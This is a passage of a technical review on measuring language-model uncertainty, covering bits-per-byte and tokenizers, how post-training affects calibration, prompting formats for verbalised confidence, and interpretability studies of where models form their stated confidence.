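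Biderman and colleagues describe bits-per-byte as independent of tokenization. Schaeffer and Koyejo disagree, and they support their case with models that have learned nothing. An untrained model gives every token in its vocabulary about the same probability. Its perplexity therefore equals the size of its vocabulary, which is about 50,000 with GPT-2's tokenizer and 128,000 with Llama 3's. If bits-per-byte were really independent of the tokenizer, all untrained models would have the same score. They do not, because

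bits-per-byte = tokens per byte × bits per token

A larger vocabulary lowers the number of tokens per byte but raises the number of bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, an untrained model's lowest score was 3.24 bits per byte, with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. With a million tokens, the score was 3.93. The vocabulary size that gave the lowest score was about 8,000 for computer code and 117,000 for Russian. For Chinese, the score was still falling at a million.

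Developers build vocabularies from real text. Common sequences of letters become single tokens, so a common phrase needs fewer tokens than gibberish of the same length. Even a model that has learned nothing, and gives every token the same probability, therefore gives the common phrase a higher probability. The difference comes from information about the language that is already in the tokenizer.

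This head start may not survive training, but bits-per-byte was still a poor guide to ability among trained models that differed mainly in their tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo measured it on the text of each benchmark for TokEval models with about 85 different tokenizers, and compared it with the models' scores. The strongest correlation was −0.30, on school-level word problems, where −1 would mean that lower bits-per-byte always went with a higher score. On a grammar test it was +0.02. They note that bits per character, a similar measure, does track benchmark scores across released models that also differ in size and training data. Bits-per-byte may therefore be good enough to tell a strong model from a weak one but misleading for comparing two similar models.

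No metric can fully solve the problem. Schaeffer and Koyejo list three properties that a fair metric should have:

- With a given tokenizer, only the true distribution of text gets the best expected score.
- Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score.
- Untrained models get the same score under every tokenizer.

They prove that these properties cannot all hold. Untrained models with different tokenizers generally make different predictions about text. If a text exactly follows one untrained model's predictions, the first property requires that model to score better than any model that uses the same tokenizer but makes different predictions. The second property extends this to models with other tokenizers, including the other untrained model. The two untrained models therefore cannot tie, which contradicts the third property.

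| Metric | Only the truth scores best | Same predictions, same score | Untrained models tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per token | Yes | No | No |
| Bits-per-byte | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bits-per-byte minus the tokenizer's untrained score | Yes | No | Yes |

Bits-per-byte measures how compactly a model and its tokenizer together encode a text. Subtracting the untrained model's score measures how far training has moved the model. A researcher who wants to know which answer a model favours would do better to compare its scores for the possible answers.

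Magnusson and colleagues recommend using the same vocabulary for all models where possible, and say that dividing by bytes only partly solves the problem. Researchers can follow this advice when they train new models, but usually not when they download finished ones. This difficulty applies to any benchmark that compares perplexity across model families, such as ComparisonQA.

A shared vocabulary would not remove the other influences on perplexity. If the two statements above are each 45 bytes long, the common-name one comes to 0.18 bits per byte and the rare-name one to 0.47, so the known fact still looks more uncertain than the unknown one.

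### How later training changes the probabilities

Two versions of one model can have very different token probabilities even if they share a tokenizer. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers usually then train it on examples of requests and good replies, which is called instruction tuning. They often also use reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward replies more likely. The reward may reflect human preferences or come from a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

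Reinforcement learning can reduce perplexity without adding knowledge. Suppose that, on questions of a certain kind, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A base model does best in training by giving A a probability of 0.6. If reinforcement learning then rewards a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, a model that answers A with probability q, and B otherwise, receives an average reward of 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest when q is 1. As q approaches 1, the perplexity of answer A falls from 1.67 towards 1, although the model has gained no knowledge about the question. When B is the right answer, its perplexity rises from 2.5 without limit.

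Sharpening of this kind has opposite effects on the two kinds of text commonly scored, lowering the perplexity of answers the model gives and raising the perplexity of correct answers it would seldom give. Such a reward also provides no benefit for admitting ignorance. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an argument that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy.

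OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions from MMLU before and after post-training. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the post-trained model's did not.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They read the probabilities of the answer letters on MMLU and tested the tuned versions with and without the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

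| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Instruction-tuned, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Instruction-tuned, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

The models became more accurate, but their probabilities became less trustworthy, and most of the change came from the training rather than the template. The size of the effect varied widely between models. From the base version to the tuned version with the template, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. A comparison of these two tuned models' token probabilities would therefore reflect the effects of their training as well as their knowledge.

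The sharpening also occurs in free text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025, *LLM Probability Concentration*) estimated how many next tokens a model is effectively choosing between as it writes, which is close to the perplexity of its own output. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, tuning typically cut this number by a factor of 2 to 5. At the start of a reply, it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

Part of this drop comes from style. When Yang and colleagues gave base models an opening typical of tuned models, such as "Sure", the number fell in a similar way. It also tended to fall as a text grew longer, so an answer that follows a long stretch of the model's own reasoning may have a low perplexity simply because the reasoning has made it predictable.

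Researchers disagree about which stage of training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that ordinary prediction training should keep a model calibrated. If answers with 70% confidence were right only 60% of the time, lowering their probability would improve the model's predictions, so training should already have made the change. Reward-based training doesn't guarantee this correction. They measured confidence from sampled answers in three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and one tuned only on example replies were better calibrated, while one that had also gone through preference training with a method called DPO was badly miscalibrated.

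Other results suggest that instruction tuning contributes even without a reward. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models were overconfident on MMLU whichever instruction dataset they were tuned on. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested how closely models' outputs followed a set of target distributions, using total variation distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Tuned models were further from the targets than their base versions by 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.26 for Mistral 7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B. The Mistral model's developers say they tuned it on example replies, without reinforcement learning from human feedback. In OLMo 2, the distance grew at every stage of post-training.

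These findings may not conflict, since the studies measured different things. Calibration on factual questions may survive a stage of training that already makes a model worse at following a target distribution. Base models also failed some of the sampling targets, and Nakkiran and colleagues found them underconfident on school-level maths problems when they reasoned first. The most common final answer was almost always right, but it made up too small a share of the samples.

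Reinforcement learning with checkable answers, now standard for reasoning models, adds to the concentration. *STARE* (2026) reports that the usual algorithms often cause "policy entropy collapse", in which the model's choices narrow sharply during training, and proposes a way to prevent it. The narrowing is uneven. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) draws on earlier findings that most of the gains from training come from a small minority of tokens, at points where the reasoning could branch. It notes that average token entropy mixes reasoning tokens with formatting tokens and successful attempts with failed ones. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so two reasoning models with equal perplexity may differ greatly at the few tokens that determine the answer.

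## How verbalised confidence is obtained, and the scale it uses

Verbalised confidence is a model's own statement of how sure it is, so obtaining it requires no token probabilities. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained a model to make such statements. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, used prompts instead, and found that models tuned on human feedback could state confidences that were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, trace two formats still in use to *Just Ask for Calibration*: one answer with one confidence, and several guesses with a probability for each. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, compared several ways of asking and found persistent miscalibration. They also averaged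 the confidences stated in repeated replies.

### From the prompt to a number

The prompts can be very short. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, used two to classify film reviews. In paraphrase, they read:

- Label this sentence negative or positive, and state from 0 to 100 how likely your label is to be right. Write only the label and the number.
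- Give your two best guesses at the label, with the probability that each is correct. Write nothing else.

With the second prompt, the evaluator keeps only the confidence of the top guess.

Both prompts ask for the confidence in the same reply as the answer. The alternative is to show the model its earlier answer in a second request and ask for the confidence then. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests BSDetector, which asks afterwards whether the answer is correct, incorrect or "not sure" and scores the reply as 1, 0 or 0.5. A second request requires another call, but it also works for an answer that the model did not write.

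Researchers also choose the response format. A prompt can ask for confidence on a scale of 0–1 or 0–100, which differ mathematically only by a factor of 100. It can also ask for a labelled category, such as "almost certain", or for a set of probabilities over several candidate answers. Researchers can also interpret the model's hedging words without asking for a number.

Asking for confidence as a labelled class can reduce the number of correct answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to seven small models, once with a request for a percentage and once with ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Five of the models answered 59–76% of the questions correctly with percentages but only 0.2–4.2% with classes. The published prompt for the classes includes an instruction to classify "the answer above"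 but no instruction to answer the question, which may explain much of the drop. The result comes from one prompt, and a better-worded one might avoid the problem.

Hedging words need an extra step, because someone has to decide which number each phrase stands for. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 sentences that four language models had written at different levels of confidence, and had five people rate each from 0 to 100. Only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings passed a check that removed those far from the average for the intended level. Some raters had ignored the instructions, but people who follow them can also disagree. Tao and colleagues consider both 30% and 70% reasonable for "I believe the answer is apple".

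They then trained a small model to convert hedges into numbers. Its typical error on the test sentences was about 7 points. The test used only sentences that had kept at least three ratings after the check, so the error on ordinary hedges is probably larger.

Whether hedges or numbers work better depends on the model. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4's hedges had an AUROC of 0.818 when the prompt told it to hedge if unsure, compared with 0.492 for its numbers. For GPT-5, the AUROC was 0.528 for hedges and 0.723 for numbers.

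### Parsing and missing replies

A program then has to extract the confidence from the reply. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, ask for the answer on one line and the confidence on another, and specify that the confidence must be a whole number. When they left out the whole-number instruction in pilot runs, about 8% of replies contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90". They exclude replies that do not follow the format.

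Excluding replies is harmless only if the excluded ones resemble the rest. In Cacioli's study, the program failed to read a confidence for 18.8% of correct answers but only 10.1% of wrong ones. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and replies are excluded at these rates, about 49 correct and 36 wrong answers remain. Its measured accuracy falls from 60% to 57.5%, which makes the model look more overconfident than it is.

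Refusals raise a similar problem. Tao and colleagues count "I don't know" as zero confidence when they compute AUROC, but leave it out of the ECE. Suppose a model gives four correct and four wrong answers, all at 90% confidence, and refuses two more questions. Without the refusals, every correct answer ties with every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5. If the refusals count as wrong answers with zero confidence, the AUROC rises to 0.67, even though the model still states the same confidence for its correct and wrong answers.

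### Replies cluster on a few values

A 0–100 scale has 101 whole numbers, but models use few of them. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B gave only eight different values on 872 film reviews, and more than half of its replies were exactly 95%. Across four classification tasks, each model's five most common values made up an average of 92% of replies for Qwen3-32B and 96% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both shares were still about 90% when the models reasoned first.

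Clustering limits where a user can set a cut-off. On the film reviews, a user who rejected the least confident 23.6% of Qwen3-32B's labels would have 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next available cut-off rejects 39.7% and gives 98.7% accuracy. A user who needs 98% must therefore reject another 16% of the labels, although the first cut-off is only 0.1 percentage points short.

A model's tendency to repeat one confidence value would be less of a problem if its answers were right 90% of the time when it wrote "90". Dai and Wang tested this with six models on the benchmarks MMLU, GSM8K (school-level maths problems) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

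| Model | Most common reply | Share of replies | Accuracy at that reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% |

Answers were 79% accurate both when Llama 4 Maverick stated a confidence of 90 and when Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100. Comparing only the stated numbers would suggest that Gemini had better grounds for confidence. Each of the six models also mostly used a few values, with its three most common making up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its replies.

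The exact accuracies may be unreliable. In the published breakdown, accuracy at the most common confidence value falls by exactly four percentage points from MMLU to GSM8K, and by exactly four more from GSM8K to TruthfulQA, for all six models. Real measurements are rarely so regular. The evidence for the clustering is stronger, since Merdjanovska and colleagues found it independently with other models and tasks.

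### Many replies sit near the ceiling

Small models often state near-maximum confidence whatever the question. The seven models Cacioli tested, which have 3 to 9 billion parameters, stated confidence of 95% or more in 91.7% of their readable replies on average. Two of them, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, gave more than 500 replies without ever stating confidence below 50%.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) summarises this finding as ceiling rates above 90% in models of this size. The average was above 90%, but the rates for individual models ranged from 72.4% to 96.8%. The paper also reports a new measurement, in which Gemma 3 4B had a ceiling rate of 97.7% on 1,000 trivia questions and answered 57.2% of them correctly.

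Scores that hardly vary cannot rank answers well. The AUROC was 0.554 for Gemma 3 4B and between 0.527 and 0.683 for the seven earlier models. Most answers tie at the top score, so the ranking depends on the few that score lower. All these results come from one short prompt, with the model choosing the most likely token at each step, and a different prompt might produce more varied scores.

Training can also move replies away from the top of the scale. In an exploratory follow-up to a planned experiment that had failed, Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions from Gemma 3 4B. He then trained the model to state a confidence based on how many of the ten were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all. The retrained model gave either 5% or 95% on all but eight of the 1,000 test questions. It was right on 22.3% of the answers marked 5% and 77.1% of those marked 95%. AUROC rose to 0.774,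 although accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points. The two numbers labelled a weaker and a stronger group of answers, and their values came from the training targets.

### Changing the scale changes the result

To compare replies on different scales, Dai and Wang convert a reply c on a scale from l to u into

(c − l) / (u − l)

A reply of 90 converts to a confidence of 0.90 on a 0–100 scale, but to 0.75 on a 60–100 scale where the prompt defines 60 as no confidence. A model that adapted fully to the 60–100 scale would write 96 where it used to write 90.

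The models adapted poorly. On the 60–100 scale, their replies stayed bunched near the top and became less informative. Dai and Wang measure informativeness with the M-ratio, which compares how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones against a benchmark based on its performance on the task. The ideal value is 1. The ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen3-30B. On an unusual scale of 3–38, between 8.6% and 21.2% of replies fell well outside the permitted range, depending on the model, and at least 58% were still multiples of five.

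Among the scales that start at zero, 0–20 worked best. Compared with 0–100, it raised the M-ratio for all seven models in this part of the study, for example from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. It also lowered the ECE of the six main models by 0.02 to 0.04. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the improvement in calibration came from the scale rather than from better answers.

A scale with fewer options is not always better. The 0–5 scale gave the weakest separation for every model. When Merdjanovska and colleagues tried a 0–9 scale, Qwen3-32B's five most common values made up 99% of its replies, up from 92%. The scores were about as useful for rejecting doubtful labels as before.

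### Averaging over the digit tokens

When a model writes "95", the reply shows only the digits it selected. The model also gave some probability to other digits, and Merdjanovska and colleagues use these probabilities to compute a finer score. For a two-digit number, they calculate

confidence = Σ 10d · P(first digit = d) + Σ d · P(second digit = d)

where each sum runs over the digits d from 0 to 9.

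Suppose a model writes "95" after giving the first digit a probability of 0.7 for 9, 0.2 for 8 and 0.1 for 7. Weighting 90, 80 and 70 by these probabilities gives 63 + 16 + 7 = 86. If the second digit has a probability of 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0, it adds 4, for a confidence of 90. If the first digit instead had a probability of 0.95 for 9 and 0.05 for 8, and the second digit's probabilities were the same, the model could still write "95", but the confidence would be 93.5.

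The formula is approximate because it treats the digits as independent. An API returns probabilities for the second digit only after the first digit the model wrote, so the probabilities that would have followed a different first digit are unknown. This has little effect on the result because the first digit counts ten times as much as the second. The method also requires a tokenizer that gives each digit its own token. As written, the formula does not cover a reply of 100, which was the most common reply from each of two models in Dai and Wang's study.

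For Qwen3-32B, averaging increased the number of distinct values from at most 12 per task to between 630 and 2,227. A user who wanted 98% accuracy on the film reviews now had to reject 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%. Average AUROC rose slightly, from 0.661 to 0.670. ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234, and the scores remained about as overconfident as before.

The method also depends on logprobs. OpenAI returns up to 20 alternatives per position, enough to cover ten digits, but several of the newest API-only models return no logprobs. Merdjanovska and colleagues could not use the method on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they accessed through Amazon Bedrock. Where the method works, a researcher could also compute the perplexity of the model's answer, so it helps least with the models for which verbalised confidence is the only option.

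### Single reports, repeated reports and distributions

A researcher who sees only the model's text can ask the same question several times or ask for more than one answer. Wang and colleagues have the model list the possible answers and give them probabilities that add up to 1. For open-ended questions, they add "None of the above" to cover answers the model has not listed. A reply might give Canberra 0.6, Sydney 0.25, Melbourne 0.05 and "None of the above" 0.1. Raising Canberra to 0.9 would mean lowering the other three to a total of 0.1. Prompts that ask for separate guesses don't require the probabilities to add up to 1, and the paper gives an example in which two guesses total 110%.

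Wang and Zhang compared these formats on three sets of open-ended questions with Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. The models reasoned before answering. For the repeated version, each model answered every question five times, with more randomness in its choice of tokens. The averages over all models and question sets were:

| Format | AUROC, one reply | AUROC, five replies | ECE, one reply | ECE, five replies |
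|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, one confidence | 0.722 | 0.808 | 0.235 | 0.121 |
| Two guesses | 0.746 | 0.820 | 0.210 | 0.119 |
| Distribution over answers | 0.771 | 0.825 | 0.141 | 0.086 |
| Hedging words | 0.698 | 0.790 | 0.254 | 0.146 |

The distribution performed best in every column, and using five replies worked better than using one in every row. Average answer accuracy stayed between 68.8% and 70.5%, so the differences came almost entirely from the confidence scores.

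Repeated reports contain information that a single report lacks. Wang and Zhang group the five answers by meaning, average the stated confidence within each group and choose the group with the highest average, so the result depends on the answers as well as the confidence. Methods that ignored stated confidence and used only the similarity between sampled answers reached average AUROCs of 0.756 to 0.783, better than most single reports but below all the repeated ones.

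Averaging repeated confidence reports may not improve calibration. When Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged four reports from Qwen3-32B on their classification tasks, AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.678, but ECE went from 0.235 to 0.238. The mean of several numbers near 95 is still near 95, so averaging smooths the scores without correcting their general level.

Combining repeated replies can even make good calibration worse. GPT-5-mini correctly answered 95.6% of the questions in CoQA, a test based on conversations, and the confidence it reported in a single reply had an ECE of 0.010. Combining five replies raised the ECE to 0.108. Wang and Zhang suggest that a few inconsistent replies pulled the combined confidence below the model's high accuracy.

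Distributions also did better in the original tests by Wang and colleagues. On open-ended questions, GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.277 with a single confidence and 0.100 with a distribution. The distribution's ECE rose to 0.126 without "None of the above" and to 0.175 without the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. For the much smaller Qwen3-4B, removing "None of the above" raised the ECE from 0.331 to 0.501, probably because the model then had to divide all the probability among the few answers it had generated.

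Competition-level maths was an exception. When Qwen3-4B gave a distribution instead of a single confidence, its accuracy fell from 73.4% to 67.0%, its AUROC fell from 0.741 to 0.653, and its ECE rose from 0.239 to 0.305. Wang and colleagues explain that step-by-step calculation usually leads to one result, which leaves the model with few plausible alternatives to list.

The choice of format can change the stated confidence far more than it changes the answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, Wang and Zhang measured an accuracy of 26.5% for Qwen3-4B when it stated a single confidence and 25.0% when it stated a distribution. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.643 with the single confidence and 0.198 with the distribution. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 91% with the single confidence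 and 45% with the distribution.

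## What verbalised confidence reflects inside the model

When a model writes "90%", the number could come directly from the token probabilities that produced the answer. Verbalised confidence would then be much the same measurement as perplexity, expressed in words. The number could also come from a separate evaluation of the answer, which uses information that the token probabilities lack. Neuroscientists who study confidence in people call these the first-order and second-order accounts. Verbalised confidence should rise and fall with the answer's logprobs under the first-order account, whereas under the second-order account a model could state low confidence in an answer whose tokens all had high probability.

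### Where Gemma 3 27B forms its confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, researchers at Google DeepMind tested both accounts on the company's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, a list of ten confidence classes and a final colon, after which the model wrote its choice. The model reads from left to right, so any confidence information present at the line break must have formed before it read the request for a confidence class.

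At each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record these numbers, change them and see how the output changes.

Steering adds a fixed pattern to the activations. Here the pattern was the average activation from 25 questions with the highest stated confidence minus the average from 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the pattern did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered that confidence. The effect peaked in layers 21–25 of 62 at the line break and in layers 30–35 at the final colon. Steering had no effect at the token just before the answer, whose activations produce the answer's first token. If the model read its confidence directly from the answer's probabilities, changes there should have affected it.

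Patching restores a model's original activations after deliberate damage. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, which reduced stated confidence to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at the line break alone. In layer 25, this recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while doing the same at the next token recovered none.

To test whether the line break stores more than the content of the answer, the researchers also swapped its activations between questions. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence on a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the stated confidence on the low-confidence question. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect. Since the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same, the swapped activations must have carried information about confidence.

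Finally, the researchers cut the links that let one token draw on another. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, cutting the link from the colon to the line break changed about 21% of the digits. Cutting the colon's direct links to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. Gemma therefore seems to assess the answer as soon as the answer is complete and retrieve that assessment when stating its confidence. With the longer prompt, cutting the link to the line break had no effect, possibly because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between.

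The line break played a similar role in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The researchers used only one wording for each response format and did not test whether an instruction to sound cautious changes the model's assessment or only how it expresses it.

### How much the token probabilities explain

The same study measured how well the answer's average logprob predicted Gemma's stated confidence. When the model gave the answer and the confidence in one run, the correlation was 0.23, and the logprob explained 4.9% of the variance in confidence. It explained 8.4% when the model rated its earlier answer in a separate run. Combining the study's six summaries of the logprobs raised this to 10.0%. Activations at the line break explained a further 38% of the variance.

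Gemma's reported confidence in the first run explained only 40% of the variance in its reported confidence in the second, so no predictor could be expected to explain all the variance. The logprobs explained little even compared with that 40%.

This is strong evidence against the simplest first-order account, in which the model converts its answer's perplexity into a percentage. It is weaker evidence against an account based on all the answers the model might have given, because the six summaries describe only the wording it chose. An answer's probability is divided among its possible wordings, so a report based on their combined probability might correlate only weakly with the logprobs of the chosen wording.

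A model's stated confidence also depends on whom the prompt credits with the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for their confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. When the prompt attributed the answers to the user, they added up to between 135% and 243%, depending on the method of measurement. When it presented the same answers as the model's own, the totals rose to between 198% and 315%. The stated confidence is therefore not based only on how well the answer fits the question.

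### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

A model's activations may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in models from three families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one prompt, they asked the model to solve a problem. In another, they asked how confident it was that it could solve the problem and told it not to attempt a solution. They measured accuracy by sampling 50 solutions to each problem.

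They then fitted linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the model's activations. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, one probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy on test questions, and another explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of possible activations. Cosine similarity compares two directions and is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine similarity between the accuracy and confidence probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains useful information about its own accuracy but does not use it when stating confidence.

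Two quantities can be related even when their directions are at right angles. The axes of a chart of height against weight are at right angles, yet taller people tend to be heavier. Miao and Ungar also compared groups of ten directions and found them about as far apart as random groups, but this doesn't rule out a relationship either. The result also depends on the method. The two probes came from different prompts, and when Miao and Ungar derived both directions from the confidence prompt, by subtracting average activations, the similarity reached 0.26.

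The Gemma study and the Qwen result mostly address different questions. The DeepMind researchers studied confidence in an existing answer and compared it with that answer's token probabilities. Miao and Ungar studied a forecast made before any answer existed and compared it with accuracy. Verbalised confidence can come from a separate evaluation, as the Gemma experiments suggest, and that evaluation can still predict accuracy poorly. The findings would conflict only if the near-zero similarity meant that stated confidence contains no information about correctness. Gemma's stated confidence did contain such information, with an AUROC of 0.71. To settle the matter, researchers would need to measure both directions in one model after it has answered.

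Miao and Ungar also used the accuracy probe to correct the model's stated confidence, steering the model on each question until its stated confidence matched the probe's estimate. On competition mathematics, this lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5 7B. The probe was fitted on labelled data, so the improvement shows that the activations contain information needed for better calibration, but not that the model would use it unaided.

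Other components may raise confidence regardless of the evaluation. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced high confidence in wrong answers to a small set of components, mainly in the middle and later layers of two models with about 3 billion parameters. Disabling fewer than 0.6% of the connections in their map of each model removed 74–79% of that model's preference for high confidence scores over low ones. They selected wrong answers for which substituting the true answer lowered the model's confidence, so the result may not apply to overconfidence in general.

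Steering these components in Llama 3.2 3B reduced ECE on a set of factual questions from 0.570 to 0.020, with a Brier score of 0.161. A model that was right 20% of the time and always stated 20% confidence would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. Steering may therefore have lowered stated confidence overall without making it better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

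If confidence is more than a phrase the model writes on request, it should also affect what the model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether it affects a model's decision to answer a question. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other models 1,000 factual questions with four options, then repeated the questions with an added fifth option of not answering. In a separate request, they asked the models how confident they were in their first-round answers.

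Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% when steered towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. When it did answer, its accuracy was 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme.

This is causal evidence about confidence based on token probabilities, not about verbalised confidence. Kumaran and colleagues built the steering pattern by contrasting questions where the best answer was much more probable than not answering with questions where it was only slightly more probable. The pattern was therefore closely tied to the choice it was meant to influence, whether to answer, so a large effect is less surprising.

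The evidence for verbalised confidence is statistical. In all four models, verbalised confidence predicted which questions the model declined, even after the analysis accounted for token-based confidence and question difficulty. Token-based confidence also predicted this independently, and the correlation between the two measures was only about 0.3 to 0.4. The models stated their confidence in a separate request, so writing the number cannot have caused the decision to decline. A shared internal evaluation could explain both the stated confidence and the decision.

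Gemma's activations just before its answer support this explanation. They accounted for 39% of the variance in stated confidence, including 27 percentage points that token-based confidence could not explain. In the earlier Gemma study, changing the activations at that position had no effect on stated confidence. But the tasks differed, and with multiple-choice questions the model has already read every possible answer by that point, so it can start evaluating them sooner.

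### Reasoning before reporting

All the Gemma results above come from prompts that discouraged reasoning. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) varied how much DeepSeek-R1-32B reasoned before it answered and stated its confidence. On 270 questions, the AUROC of the stated confidence was 0.56 without reasoning and 0.80 after 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning. Accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed near 95% for correct answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

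Better answers do not explain all of the improvement. On questions that required only recalling a fact, 200 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but accuracy only from 51% to 53%. While reasoning, a model can write down rival answers, and its confidence can then reflect how plausible they were. When a second model estimated confidence from the reasoning alone, its estimates were about as reliable as DeepSeek's own.

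Podolak and Verma infer that the model has no hidden sense of confidence to report and has to create one by exploring possible answers, but their evidence doesn't establish this. An AUROC near 0.5 shows only that the reported confidence was uninformative. The activations could still have been informative, since Miao and Ungar found information in activations that did not reach the report. DeepSeek-R1 was also trained to reason first, so answering immediately is unusual for it. The second model's success shows that the reasoning contained enough information to estimate the confidence, but DeepSeek may have used other information too.

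DeepMind's tests on another reasoning model, Magistral Small, suggest how the two views might fit together. Information about confidence built up during the reasoning and peaked at its end. Swapping the activations at the line break after the answer still shifted the stated confidence, as in Gemma, but erasing them did not disrupt the confidence report, presumably because the model could recover the same information from the reasoning.

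Miao and Ungar found that when a single prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution, the accuracy and confidence directions became opposed, with a cosine similarity of −0.63 in one layer. They call this "reasoning contamination", but their prompt asked for the confidence first, and they recorded the activations before the model had written any solution. The result therefore concerns asking for two things at once, and does not show that confidence gets worse after reasoning.

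### Habitual levels of confidence

Models also differ in how high their stated confidence usually is. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness. The models had to match the answers to three writers, a male of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45, and state a confidence in each match. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Without any information about the source of the texts, the results were:

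| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

The most accurate model had lower stated confidence than four of the others, and the least accurate model had the highest. Within each model, stated confidence poorly predicted which matches were right, and its correlation with correctness ranged from −0.27 to +0.12 when Lee pooled this test with three variants of the prompt. Lee therefore describes stated confidence as a trait of the model rather than a signal about a particular answer.

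The study used only three texts, which Lee chose because the youngest writer sounded the most formal. Its 1,081 sessions repeat the same small puzzle, so the accuracies are weak evidence of how well these models judge other texts.

Larger studies support part of Lee's description. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. In one set, LifeEval, the prompt gives a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within a given number of years. The score for each guess is the true probability that it is that close, based on US life tables. The best possible average score was 56.8%.

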